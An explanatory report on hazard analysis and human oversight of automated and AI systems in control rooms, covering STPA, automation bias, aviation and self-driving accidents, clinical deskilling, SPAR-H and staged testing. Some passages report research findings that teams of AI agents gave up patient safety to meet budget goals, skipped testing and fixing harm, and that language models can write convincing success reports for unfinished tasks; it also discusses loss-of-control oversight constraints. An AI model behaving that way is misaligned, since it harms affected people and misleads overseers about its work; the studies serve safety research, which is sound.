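Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that new technology was changing how accidents happen and that engineers needed an accident model that included social and organisational factors. In her model, an accident results from inadequate control, with or without a failed part. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the method of hazard analysis that she built on it. The *STPA Handbook*, which she wrote with John Thomas in 2018, divides it into four steps:

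1. **Define the purpose of the analysis.** Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and they decide where the system's boundary lies.
2. **Model the control structure.** They draw the controllers, which may be software, operators, managers or regulators. Control actions run down the diagram to whatever each controller controls, and feedback runs back up.
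3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** They examine each control action and ask when it could lead to a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** They work out why a controller might take an unsafe action, or why a safe action might not have its intended effect.

In the third step, analysts consider four types of unsafe control action. The software that opens and closes a train's doors makes a simple example:

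| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not provide an action that is needed | The doors stay shut during a fire |
| It provides an action that causes a hazard | The doors open between stations |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The doors open just before the train stops |
| It stops an action too soon or continues it too long | The doors stop opening before the gap is wide enough for escape |

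Much of the fourth step concerns a controller's internal picture of whatever it controls, which *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) calls the process model. If this picture is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even if it follows its rules perfectly. When the controller is a human operator, analysts look for missing, late or unclear feedback, a mistaken understanding of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures or in what other people have told the operator.

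STPA needs less design detail than the other methods, so a team can start before anyone has chosen the parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes STPA as a worst-case method, and it gives no probabilities, so an operator with a limited budget needs another way to decide which scenarios to deal with first.

Another method, Erik Hollnagel's functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), starts from ordinary work. Its users describe each function by its inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing, then ask how normal variation in several functions could combine into something dangerous. Such variation might be an analyst pausing a program to fix it and then taking a lunch break.

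### What a control-based analysis adds in Ohio

Many of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's findings concern control and feedback, although it did not use STPA. It listed the failed lines, the lost generator and the crashed servers, as a component-based method would, and then looked for weaknesses in the organisations responsible for them. One of its four groups of causes was that FirstEnergy "did not recognize or understand the deteriorating condition of its system".

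In STPA's terms, the operators lacked feedback and had a wrong process model. The computers had alerted the IT staff to the server failures, but FirstEnergy had no effective procedure for passing that information to the control room or for testing its monitoring tools after a repair. The operators believed their information was current and used it to discount the callers who were right. The unsafe control action was of the first type, a needed action that nobody took. After the line failure at 15:05, the grid could no longer survive the loss of any one further part. The operators needed to restore that margin, but they didn't know it was gone.

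Johnson's *Establishing Public Policy as a Primary Cause of Engineering Failure* traces the causes of the accident further back. Its diagrams separate events from rule violations and from vulnerabilities, which are conditions that threaten safety before anything happens. One vulnerability was that MISO's staff relied on monitoring software that MISO officially regarded as still under development. In another branch of the analysis, Johnson notes that the alarm system had failed before and that FirstEnergy had decided to replace it but had not yet done so.

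These analyses had the benefit of hindsight. Once investigators know that the alarms failed silently, they can easily see where a feedback path should have been. A team using STPA in 2002 might not have found this weakness among the hundreds of others it could have listed, and FirstEnergy might not have paid to fix it.

### Hazard analyses of AI systems

A control-based method is attractive for AI mainly because it can identify hazards that arise without any part failing. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that each AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard. Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a machine-learning system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. Bloomfield and Rushby report that these analyses found previously unrecognised hazards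 in both, arising from how people and institutions used the technology.

More recent work has applied STPA to systems closer to a control room. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes using it to design an AI tool that helps operators understand a hydrogen leak. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot that assists with breast X-rays, and covers ways the operator might misunderstand the robot. In *Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification*, Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues (2023) used STPA on voltage control in a local power distribution network. They combined it with a structured way of specifying experiments, so that engineers could test the hazard scenarios. Their case did not involve AI, but the same approach would help an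 operator who was adding it.

Researchers have also applied STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns hazards into constraints by stating that the system must not enter the hazardous state. One constraint requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed a deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If the model exceeds them, the system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. Meeting this requirement depends on measuring the model's capabilities accurately, which the hazard analysis can't do.

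A more basic difficulty with applying STPA to AI is working out why a controller might act unsafely. In a conventional system, engineers designed the components shown as boxes in the diagram, and an analyst can look for the reason in a controller's rules. In reinforcement learning, software learns a control policy from rewards, and *RL-STPA* notes that analysts must reinterpret STPA's steps because this policy is a trained neural network. They can still ask what would happen if the network closed a valve too late, but it is much harder to say why, and therefore when, it would do so.

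General-purpose models pose another problem because their developers don't know where customers will use them. Hazards lie in a system's surroundings, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that whoever builds the application must do the hazard analysis. A language model's supplier can tell a water company how often the model gives wrong answers in tests, but only people who know the waterworks can say which wrong answers would matter.

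Rismani, Smart and Jatho (2022) interviewed 30 industry practitioners for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, at a time when few AI developers were using these methods. They found existing risk management disjointed and inconsistent, and concluded that STPA and FMEA could give it a suitable structure. They based this conclusion on the practitioners' first reactions rather than on results, and called for research into how well the methods work for machine learning.

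Language models may also help with the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them for the repetitive work, since an STPA generates many linked items that analysts must keep consistent. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses them to support engineers who analyse machine-learning software. However, two teams relying on the same model could overlook the same hazards.

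### How much the method and the analyst matter

Leveson (2003) reported that, in an early example, STPA was more complete than a fault tree analysis. Since she invented STPA, comparisons by other people are stronger evidence.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three methods using 21 students in three groups of seven. The groups analysed the software of a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system, and so tried all three. The researchers counted the safety requirements the groups derived.

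| Method | Average share of all reported requirements | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements and the widest range, but it took the longest. The percentages in the first column are shares of what the students reported. Nobody knows how many requirements a perfect analysis would have produced, so the 44% does not mean that STPA found 44% of the hazards. The count also weights trivial and vital requirements equally. Most of the participants were beginners, and an experienced engineer might get much more out of a fault tree.

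Comparisons in hospitals suggest that no single method finds every risk. *Assessing the Validity of Prospective Hazard Analysis Methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports two workshops on the same clinic for patients taking blood thinners. A healthcare version of failure mode and effect analysis (FMEA) produced 72 risks and a structured "what if" discussion produced 61, but each method found fewer than half of the risks the other found. Results can also differ when different teams use the same method. In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2009), two groups of hospital staff ran an FMEA on the same process for giving antibiotics, and only a small minority of the failures appeared on both lists.

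Analysts can disagree even after an accident, when they have the same facts. Johnson quotes a commentator, Harris, who called the 2003 blackout a "Rorschach test" in which people saw evidence for whatever already worried them about the electricity industry. Some blamed deregulation of the electricity markets, and others blamed political interference in them. Johnson diagrammed the evidence for each side without trying to prove either right.

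The objection is a good reason not to treat a hazard list as complete or read much into its length. It is a weaker reason to skip the analysis, since an operator who skips it will have no list. Potts and colleagues recommended combining several methods and sources of data. This takes more work, but if two lists overlap little, the operator can tell that a third team would probably find more hazards.

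### Failures among AI agents

Some companies now give work to teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as file access and messaging. A team can fail in ways that a test of one agent would not reveal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team running on the same model by giving both the same task. In the team, one manager agent divided the work among eight coder agents, which each built a part. The researchers ran each arrangement on five of Anthropic's Claude models, typically about 30 times per model.

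In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The researchers chose figures that made it impossible to meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27, which would exceed the budget at $4,000 each.

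Teams usually gave up more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So an operator could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model's general ability or from its gap on another task.

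Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software as a whole, and when they found harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the whole system, discovered harm and attempted a fix, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is weaker because another Claude model already had each run's outcome when it classified the behaviour from transcripts, although it had to support its labels with quotations. In the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

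The researchers then tried several remedies. A group chat didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished product, with authority to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this raised the average safety score about 32 points above the ordinary team's. There was a similar gap between FirstEnergy's IT staff and its operators. The IT staff looked after the servers, the operators looked after the grid, and no procedure required anyone to check that the alarms worked after a restart.

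In a further test, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some with benign requests and some with ethically dubious ones. Teams running on Opus 4.1 again did worse than a single agent, while those with an independent ethics lead did better than the single agent. The differences were smaller for most of the other models. All the agents in the study were Claude models, and they wrote software and proposals under goals that the researchers had made incompatible. None of them ran a physical process, so a grid or water operator can't use the figures to estimate how large the gap would be in a control room.

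## The operator as a safeguard

When a hazard analysis finds that an AI system could give a wrong answer or command, a common response is to have a person supervise the system. Supervision works only if the operator notices the fault, understands it, has time to respond, can do what is needed and is willing to overrule the system. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour between the first line failure and the 2003 blackout, but they didn't notice that their alarms had stopped.

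The best-known criticism of relying on operators in this way long predates today's AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks nobody knows how to automate. Operators then have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She argued that removing the easy parts of the job can make the difficult parts harder, so a more advanced control system may depend more on its operator. Her paper draws on research about process plants and flight decks, but it presents an argument rather than an experiment. Almost thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

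### Noticing the fault

Experiments on vigilance show that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, then asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working, as it later did at FirstEnergy. Some plants make operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a controller keeps correcting for a slow leak, the readings look normal until the controller can't correct any further.

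Psychologists call it "complacency" when people check automation less often than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated this in 1993 with volunteers who flew a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it varied. The effect disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task. Control-room staff usually have several tasks, and their employer hopes an AI system will be consistently reliable.

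Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it or despite contradictory information.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

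| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the six that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved overall performance (bottom row), which on its own would justify installing it. But on the six events where the aid failed and the students were the only safeguard, those who had it did far worse than those without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They knew the aid was fallible, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but this was evidently not enough to make them check it.

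Skitka then tested possible remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither kind of error fell significantly when students worked in pairs, when the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction, or when students were told in training that they must verify every instruction. Explaining the two kinds of error to them reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. The second person in each pair also had to do multiplication problems, to represent a co-pilot's other duties, so a colleague with nothing else to do might have helped more.

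A third study suggests why people follow bad instructions. Seventy students read a scenario in which a flight computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and were told how reliable each source was. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and chose the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and dismissed them. If so, putting the AI's recommendation next to the independent reading that could contradict it should help. In later experiments, however, some participants looked at the contradicting information and still discounted it or failed to take it in.

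The students had little at stake and only brief training, so the exact error rates would not carry over to a control room. But two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias in a parallel NASA simulation.

### Understanding it

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure the Airbus A330's airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The crew noticed at once that something had gone wrong, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

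According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigator, the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. By then the co-pilot at the controls had pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The BEA found that the crew never identified the stall and probably never understood that they had lost only their airspeed readings.

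The stall warning became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers treated the readings used for the warning as invalid, and the warning stopped. If the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. In STPA's terms, this feedback helped maintain the pilots' incorrect process model.

Bainbridge had described part of this problem. People who control a plant by hand build up a picture of its current state, and some came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking over. A person who has only been monitoring has much less of this picture, and has to rely on minimal information if he must act quickly.

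Machine learning makes the supervisor's job harder, because they may need to work out why a model gave an output as well as what the plant is doing. CISA and ASD’s ACSC warn that this can lengthen recovery and complicate troubleshooting. Bainbridge thought that if operators had to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if this was less efficient. But companies often automate a task because people can't keep up with it, as Swissgrid did, and staff can then judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company adopted the computer because human judgement was not good enough, Bainbridge thought people had no good basis for judging even that, and she called the monitor's task "impossible".

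### Having enough time

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in its 2019 report:

| Time before impact | What happened |
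|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected Herzberg but did not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements at each change, so it did not predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 seconds | It recognised an emergency but held back its response for one second, a delay intended to prevent reactions to false alarms |
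| 0.2 seconds | It sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

Nobody can respond usefully to an alert in a fifth of a second, so the design relied on the operator to see the danger without help from the machine. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

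The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, but it also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people in each car to one. Skitka's results suggest that a second person does not automatically make the first more vigilant, but a colleague in the next seat might well have objected to her using her phone. The operator was plainly at fault, but a safety argument that depends on one person watching an uneventful road for hours should have allowed for this failure, since the vigilance research was decades old.

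The time an operator has to respond depends mostly on the process. A reservoir may take hours to reach a dangerous level, while a grid can collapse in seconds. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. For somewhat slower failures, operators can gain time by practising their responses until these become automatic, which requires frequent training on a realistic simulator.

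### Being able to act

An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge pointed out that these skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over in an emergency, which requires more skill than normal operation. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their staff had learned by running the process by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

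The most discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials they raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by about eight percentage points. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who use such a tool perform without it.

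Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

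The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For example, the later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate. The drop persisted, however, after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such skill loss only in this study, and listed seasonal variation and changes in patient mix as other possible explanations.

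A Norwegian trial later found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations at three clinics and counted the examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
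| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors improved significantly while they had the AI, and no other change was significant. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting level. But three of the inexperienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss or gain.

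The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less when the tool was on. That would mean the Polish doctors had changed their habits more than they had lost knowledge. The Polish situation is more relevant to a control room, because operators will be used to having the AI when it fails and may need their own skills within minutes.

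Both studies concern visual searching by doctors, and neither shows how fast a grid operator would lose the ability to balance a network by hand. Bainbridge suggested giving operators hands-on control briefly in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. She wanted training to teach general strategies, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as separate sensors or how a machine's vibration feels to them.

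### Being willing to overrule the machine

Operators who suspect an error still have to act against a system that is usually right. A false alarm may cost money or interrupt a service, and the operator may have to explain it afterwards. People can also come to see the decision as the machine's responsibility. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt they could shift responsibility to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

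Operators can also be too willing to overrule automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She also cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Swissgrid's staff hardly used its Optimizer when it only gave advice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may have gained nothing from AI because they disliked using it.

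GridOptions, one of the first AI decision aids in a grid control room, offers the operator a set of plans for relieving an overloaded line. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the operator keeps full control. Operators may find it easier to disagree with the software when they choose between plans than when they accept or reject a single recommendation. Having several plans would not help if they all relied on the same faulty measurement.

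### Putting a number on human error

Human reliability analysis estimates how often people will fail at a task, so that engineers can include human error in a fault tree alongside equipment failures. One of the simpler methods is SPAR-H, which Gertman, Blackman and colleagues published for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2005. It starts with a base error rate of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then adjusts the base rate for eight performance-shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each factor has a list of conditions with published multipliers, and the multiplier for a normal condition is 1.

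For a diagnosis, high stress has a multiplier of 2 and so does moderate complexity. If everything else is normal, the error probability is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04, or one failure in 25 attempts. A harder case shows why the method needs a correction:

| Factor | Condition | Multiplier for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate | 10 |
| Displays and controls | Poor | 10 |
| Stress | High | 2 |

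The multipliers have a product of 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a different formula, in which M is the product of the multipliers:

error probability = (base rate × M) ÷ (base rate × (M − 1) + 1)

This gives 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67, so the operator would fail about two times in three. If the available time is inadequate, the method sets the probability of failure to 1, as it would for the alert in Tempe.

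The calculation is easy to follow, but its inputs are open to doubt. The multipliers come largely from older methods and expert judgement, with little direct measurement. The factors also overlap. A shortage of time causes stress, for example, so multiplying by both may count the same problem twice. In an international study at the Halden laboratory in Norway, 14 crews of licensed operators handled simulated nuclear emergencies, and teams of analysts predicted how the crews would do without seeing the results. The predictions differed considerably, and a later American study found large differences even between analysts who used the same method. The numbers are therefore better for finding which conditions make an error likely than for proving that a crew will fail less than once in a thousand attempts.

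Errors by an AI and the operator supervising it may not be independent. An analyst might put "the AI misses the event" and "the operator misses the event" under an AND gate and multiply their probabilities, which assumes independence. In Skitka's first experiment, students without an aid missed 3% of the six critical events, while students with an aid missed 41%. An analyst who used the unaided rate would have underestimated the probability of a joint miss by a factor of about 14. None of SPAR-H's eight factors directly represents this reliance on an aid.

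### Testing the crew in a simulator

A more direct approach is to put real crews in front of the finished system and see what they do. The US nuclear regulator's guide for reviewing control-room design, NUREG-0711, calls this integrated system validation. Its purpose is to find out whether the equipment, the software and the people together can run the plant safely. The test comes after the designers have checked the individual displays and controls, and it has several requirements:

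- **The simulator** must closely match the real control room in its appearance, its information and the way the plant responds over time.
- **The crews** should be representative of the people who will run the plant, in normal and minimum numbers, and should not come from the design team.
- **The scenarios** should cover normal operation, accidents, and failures of instruments and displays, including situations that make human error more likely.
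- **The measures** should cover the state of the plant, the crew's actions and timing, their workload and their awareness of the situation. The testers decide beforehand which results count as a failure.

If a crew fails one of the pass-or-fail measures, the designers must find out why and correct it before the design can pass. For a control room with an AI adviser, the guide's scenarios for failed instruments and displays would be the natural place to test how the crew responds to confident but wrong advice. Without such a test, designers have to assume how people will respond, as Boeing did with the pilots of the 737 MAX.

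Simulator tests have limits too. Crews know they are being tested and expect trouble, so they are probably more alert than they would be at the end of a quiet night shift. Testing a few crews in a few scenarios can expose a bad design, but it can't establish that the error rate is very low. A test lasting several days also can't reproduce the complacency that builds up over months of reliable operation.

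Recent experiments on AI advice are smaller or further from real operations. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 volunteers in four equal groups ran a simulated formaldehyde plant with different kinds of support, including an AI decision aid for one group. The volunteers had training in chemical engineering, but their average age was 25 and only some knew control-room work. In *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025), eight pilots performed a flight task in virtual reality under three conditions: with only a checklist and error correction, with guidance from a language model that adapted to them, and with guidance presented at random. These designs can compare forms of support, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often an experienced crew would miss a rare AI failure.

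### Why regulators still require people

The evidence against relying on operators comes largely from accidents and from experiments designed to expose errors. Accidents that operators prevent often go uninvestigated, so counting only failures makes operators look less reliable than they are. One rescue that was investigated was Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 like Air France 447. In October 2008, a faulty unit sent false readings to its flight control computers, which twice pitched the aircraft nose down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. The pilots regained control and landed at a nearby airfield, and all 315 people on board survived. The pilots could see and feel that the aircraft was doing something wrong, and they had the height and skill to recover. An operator whose AI gradually gives worse advice may have none of these advantages.

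Regulators still require human oversight but have become more specific about it. CISA and ASD's ACSC hold humans ultimately responsible for safety and advise companies to limit AI's active control of physical processes without a person in the loop. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. If an AI only makes recommendations, operators and engineers can put them through the company's existing procedure for approving changes. If it changes the control logic itself, the agencies want safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to trigger a human decision, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also warn that false alarms from an AI can distract operators and lead to further errors, so an AI added to help with supervision may make it harder.

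In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that people may trust AI too much or too little and says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It asks for a workable role that covers training, responsibility, alerts, and the means to override the system and recover. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. By that standard, someone who checks a day's recommendations from the FAA's SMART tool before passing them on has a realistic role, but the operator in Tempe did not if her role was to respond to the car's alert.

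Keeping people able to intervene also costs money, and the cost does not fall as the automation improves. Operators of a system that almost never fails need training to get the practice that frequent alarms would give them on the job. Bainbridge therefore expected that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in operator training.

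## Testing in stages before connection

Simulator tests with a crew come late because they need a finished control room. Most testing of an AI tool happens earlier. Engineers usually start with recorded data and move towards the live system in steps, to find as many mistakes as possible while they are still harmless. Before the first test, engineers have to decide which conditions the tests should cover.

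### The operational design domain

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions under which it should work and for which its developers have gathered evidence. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where an ODD might restrict a car to certain roads, weather and times of day. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) note in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* that aviation has adopted the idea too, and that EASA applies it to any AI-based system.

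An ODD has two parts. The taxonomy lists the parameters, such as an aircraft's altitude, and their ranges. The ontology describes how the parameters limit each other, as a car's speed limits how sharply it can turn. Suppose the ODD of a coagulant-dosing model covers water temperatures from 2°C to 28°C and turbidities from 1 to 500 units. These ranges alone include near-freezing water at maximum turbidity. If the river gets that muddy only in summer storms, nobody has evidence of how the model would dose such water, so the ontology should rule the combination out.

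Experts usually write the ODD early in development, as a table or in a structured format such as OpenODD, from the standards body ASAM. Engineers then derive test scenarios from it. "Driving at night in the rain", for example, becomes a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with precipitation above zero, and the tester picks exact starting values within those ranges.

Engineers measure test coverage against the ODD because the number of tests means little by itself. Ten thousand successful tests on clear spring water don't show how a system will perform in a storm. Full coverage is usually impractical, since ten parameters split into five bands each make almost ten million combinations. Testers therefore have to choose combinations, and they can use a hazard analysis to find the ones that matter most.

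Experts can often state the ranges but struggle to write down how parameters interact, especially when something as complex as weather links them. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the ODD from data instead:

1. Each recorded condition that belongs in the ODD becomes an anchor point.
2. Each anchor point gets a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
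3. For any new condition, the method combines the values of these functions (a₁, a₂ and so on) into a score of 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… If two anchor points give 0.5 and 0.4 and the rest give nothing, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.
4. The condition counts as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold with records they held back, after deciding what share of valid conditions they can accept excluding by mistake.
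5. If a condition known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the method narrows the bells that contribute most to its score.

A simpler approach draws a convex boundary around all the records, but this can enclose regions with no data. The new method also gives the same result regardless of the records' order, which should help with certification. The tests used synthetic data and one aviation case. The method's main limitation is that a record shows only that a condition occurred, not that an AI would handle it safely. The resulting ODD would also exclude a flood worse than any on record, which accurately reflects the evidence but doesn't help an operator who has to run the plant during such a flood.

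### The order of the stages

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to software that learns from rewards, gives a typical order for deployment: recorded data, simulation, shadow operation, limited release and full service. It also includes a replay in a digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep closely matched to one real system. For AI that will connect to physical equipment, engineers often add a stage with real hardware.

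| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The AI processes records that its developers kept out of the training data | Errors in conditions that the records contain | How the process would have responded to the AI's decisions |
| Simulation | The AI acts on a model of the process | The effects of its decisions, including dangerous ones | Anything the model leaves out |
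| Hardware in the loop | Real controllers exchange signals with a simulated plant | Delays, incompatible equipment and numerical limits | Errors in the simulated part |
| Shadow operation | The AI receives live data, but its decisions are only logged | Problems with live data, and disagreements with the existing control | The effects of its decisions |
| Limited release | The AI acts on part of the service or within tight limits | Real effects on a small scale | Rare events, and problems that appear only at full scale |
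| Full service | The AI does its whole job | Rare failures and slow changes | Nothing that happens, but by now a failure can do full damage |

### Recorded data and simulation

Tests on recorded data are quick and need few resources, but testers have to keep the answers hidden from the AI. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a strict procedure for testing AI agents. Before a batch of runs, the testers fix the tasks, the pass criteria and a set of operating points that the agent will not see. After each run, a separate script recalculates the result, at the hidden points where possible. The testers ignore the agent's report of success, since a language model can write a convincing report on a task it has not completed.

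A simulation can also show what happens after the AI makes a decision. *RL2Grid* (Donti, 2025) is a set of simulated power grid control tasks, designed with grid operators, that includes their safety constraints and some of their working rules. But most simulated grids are much smaller than real ones. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments on a small test network, calls the gap between such test cases and real grids a significant challenge.

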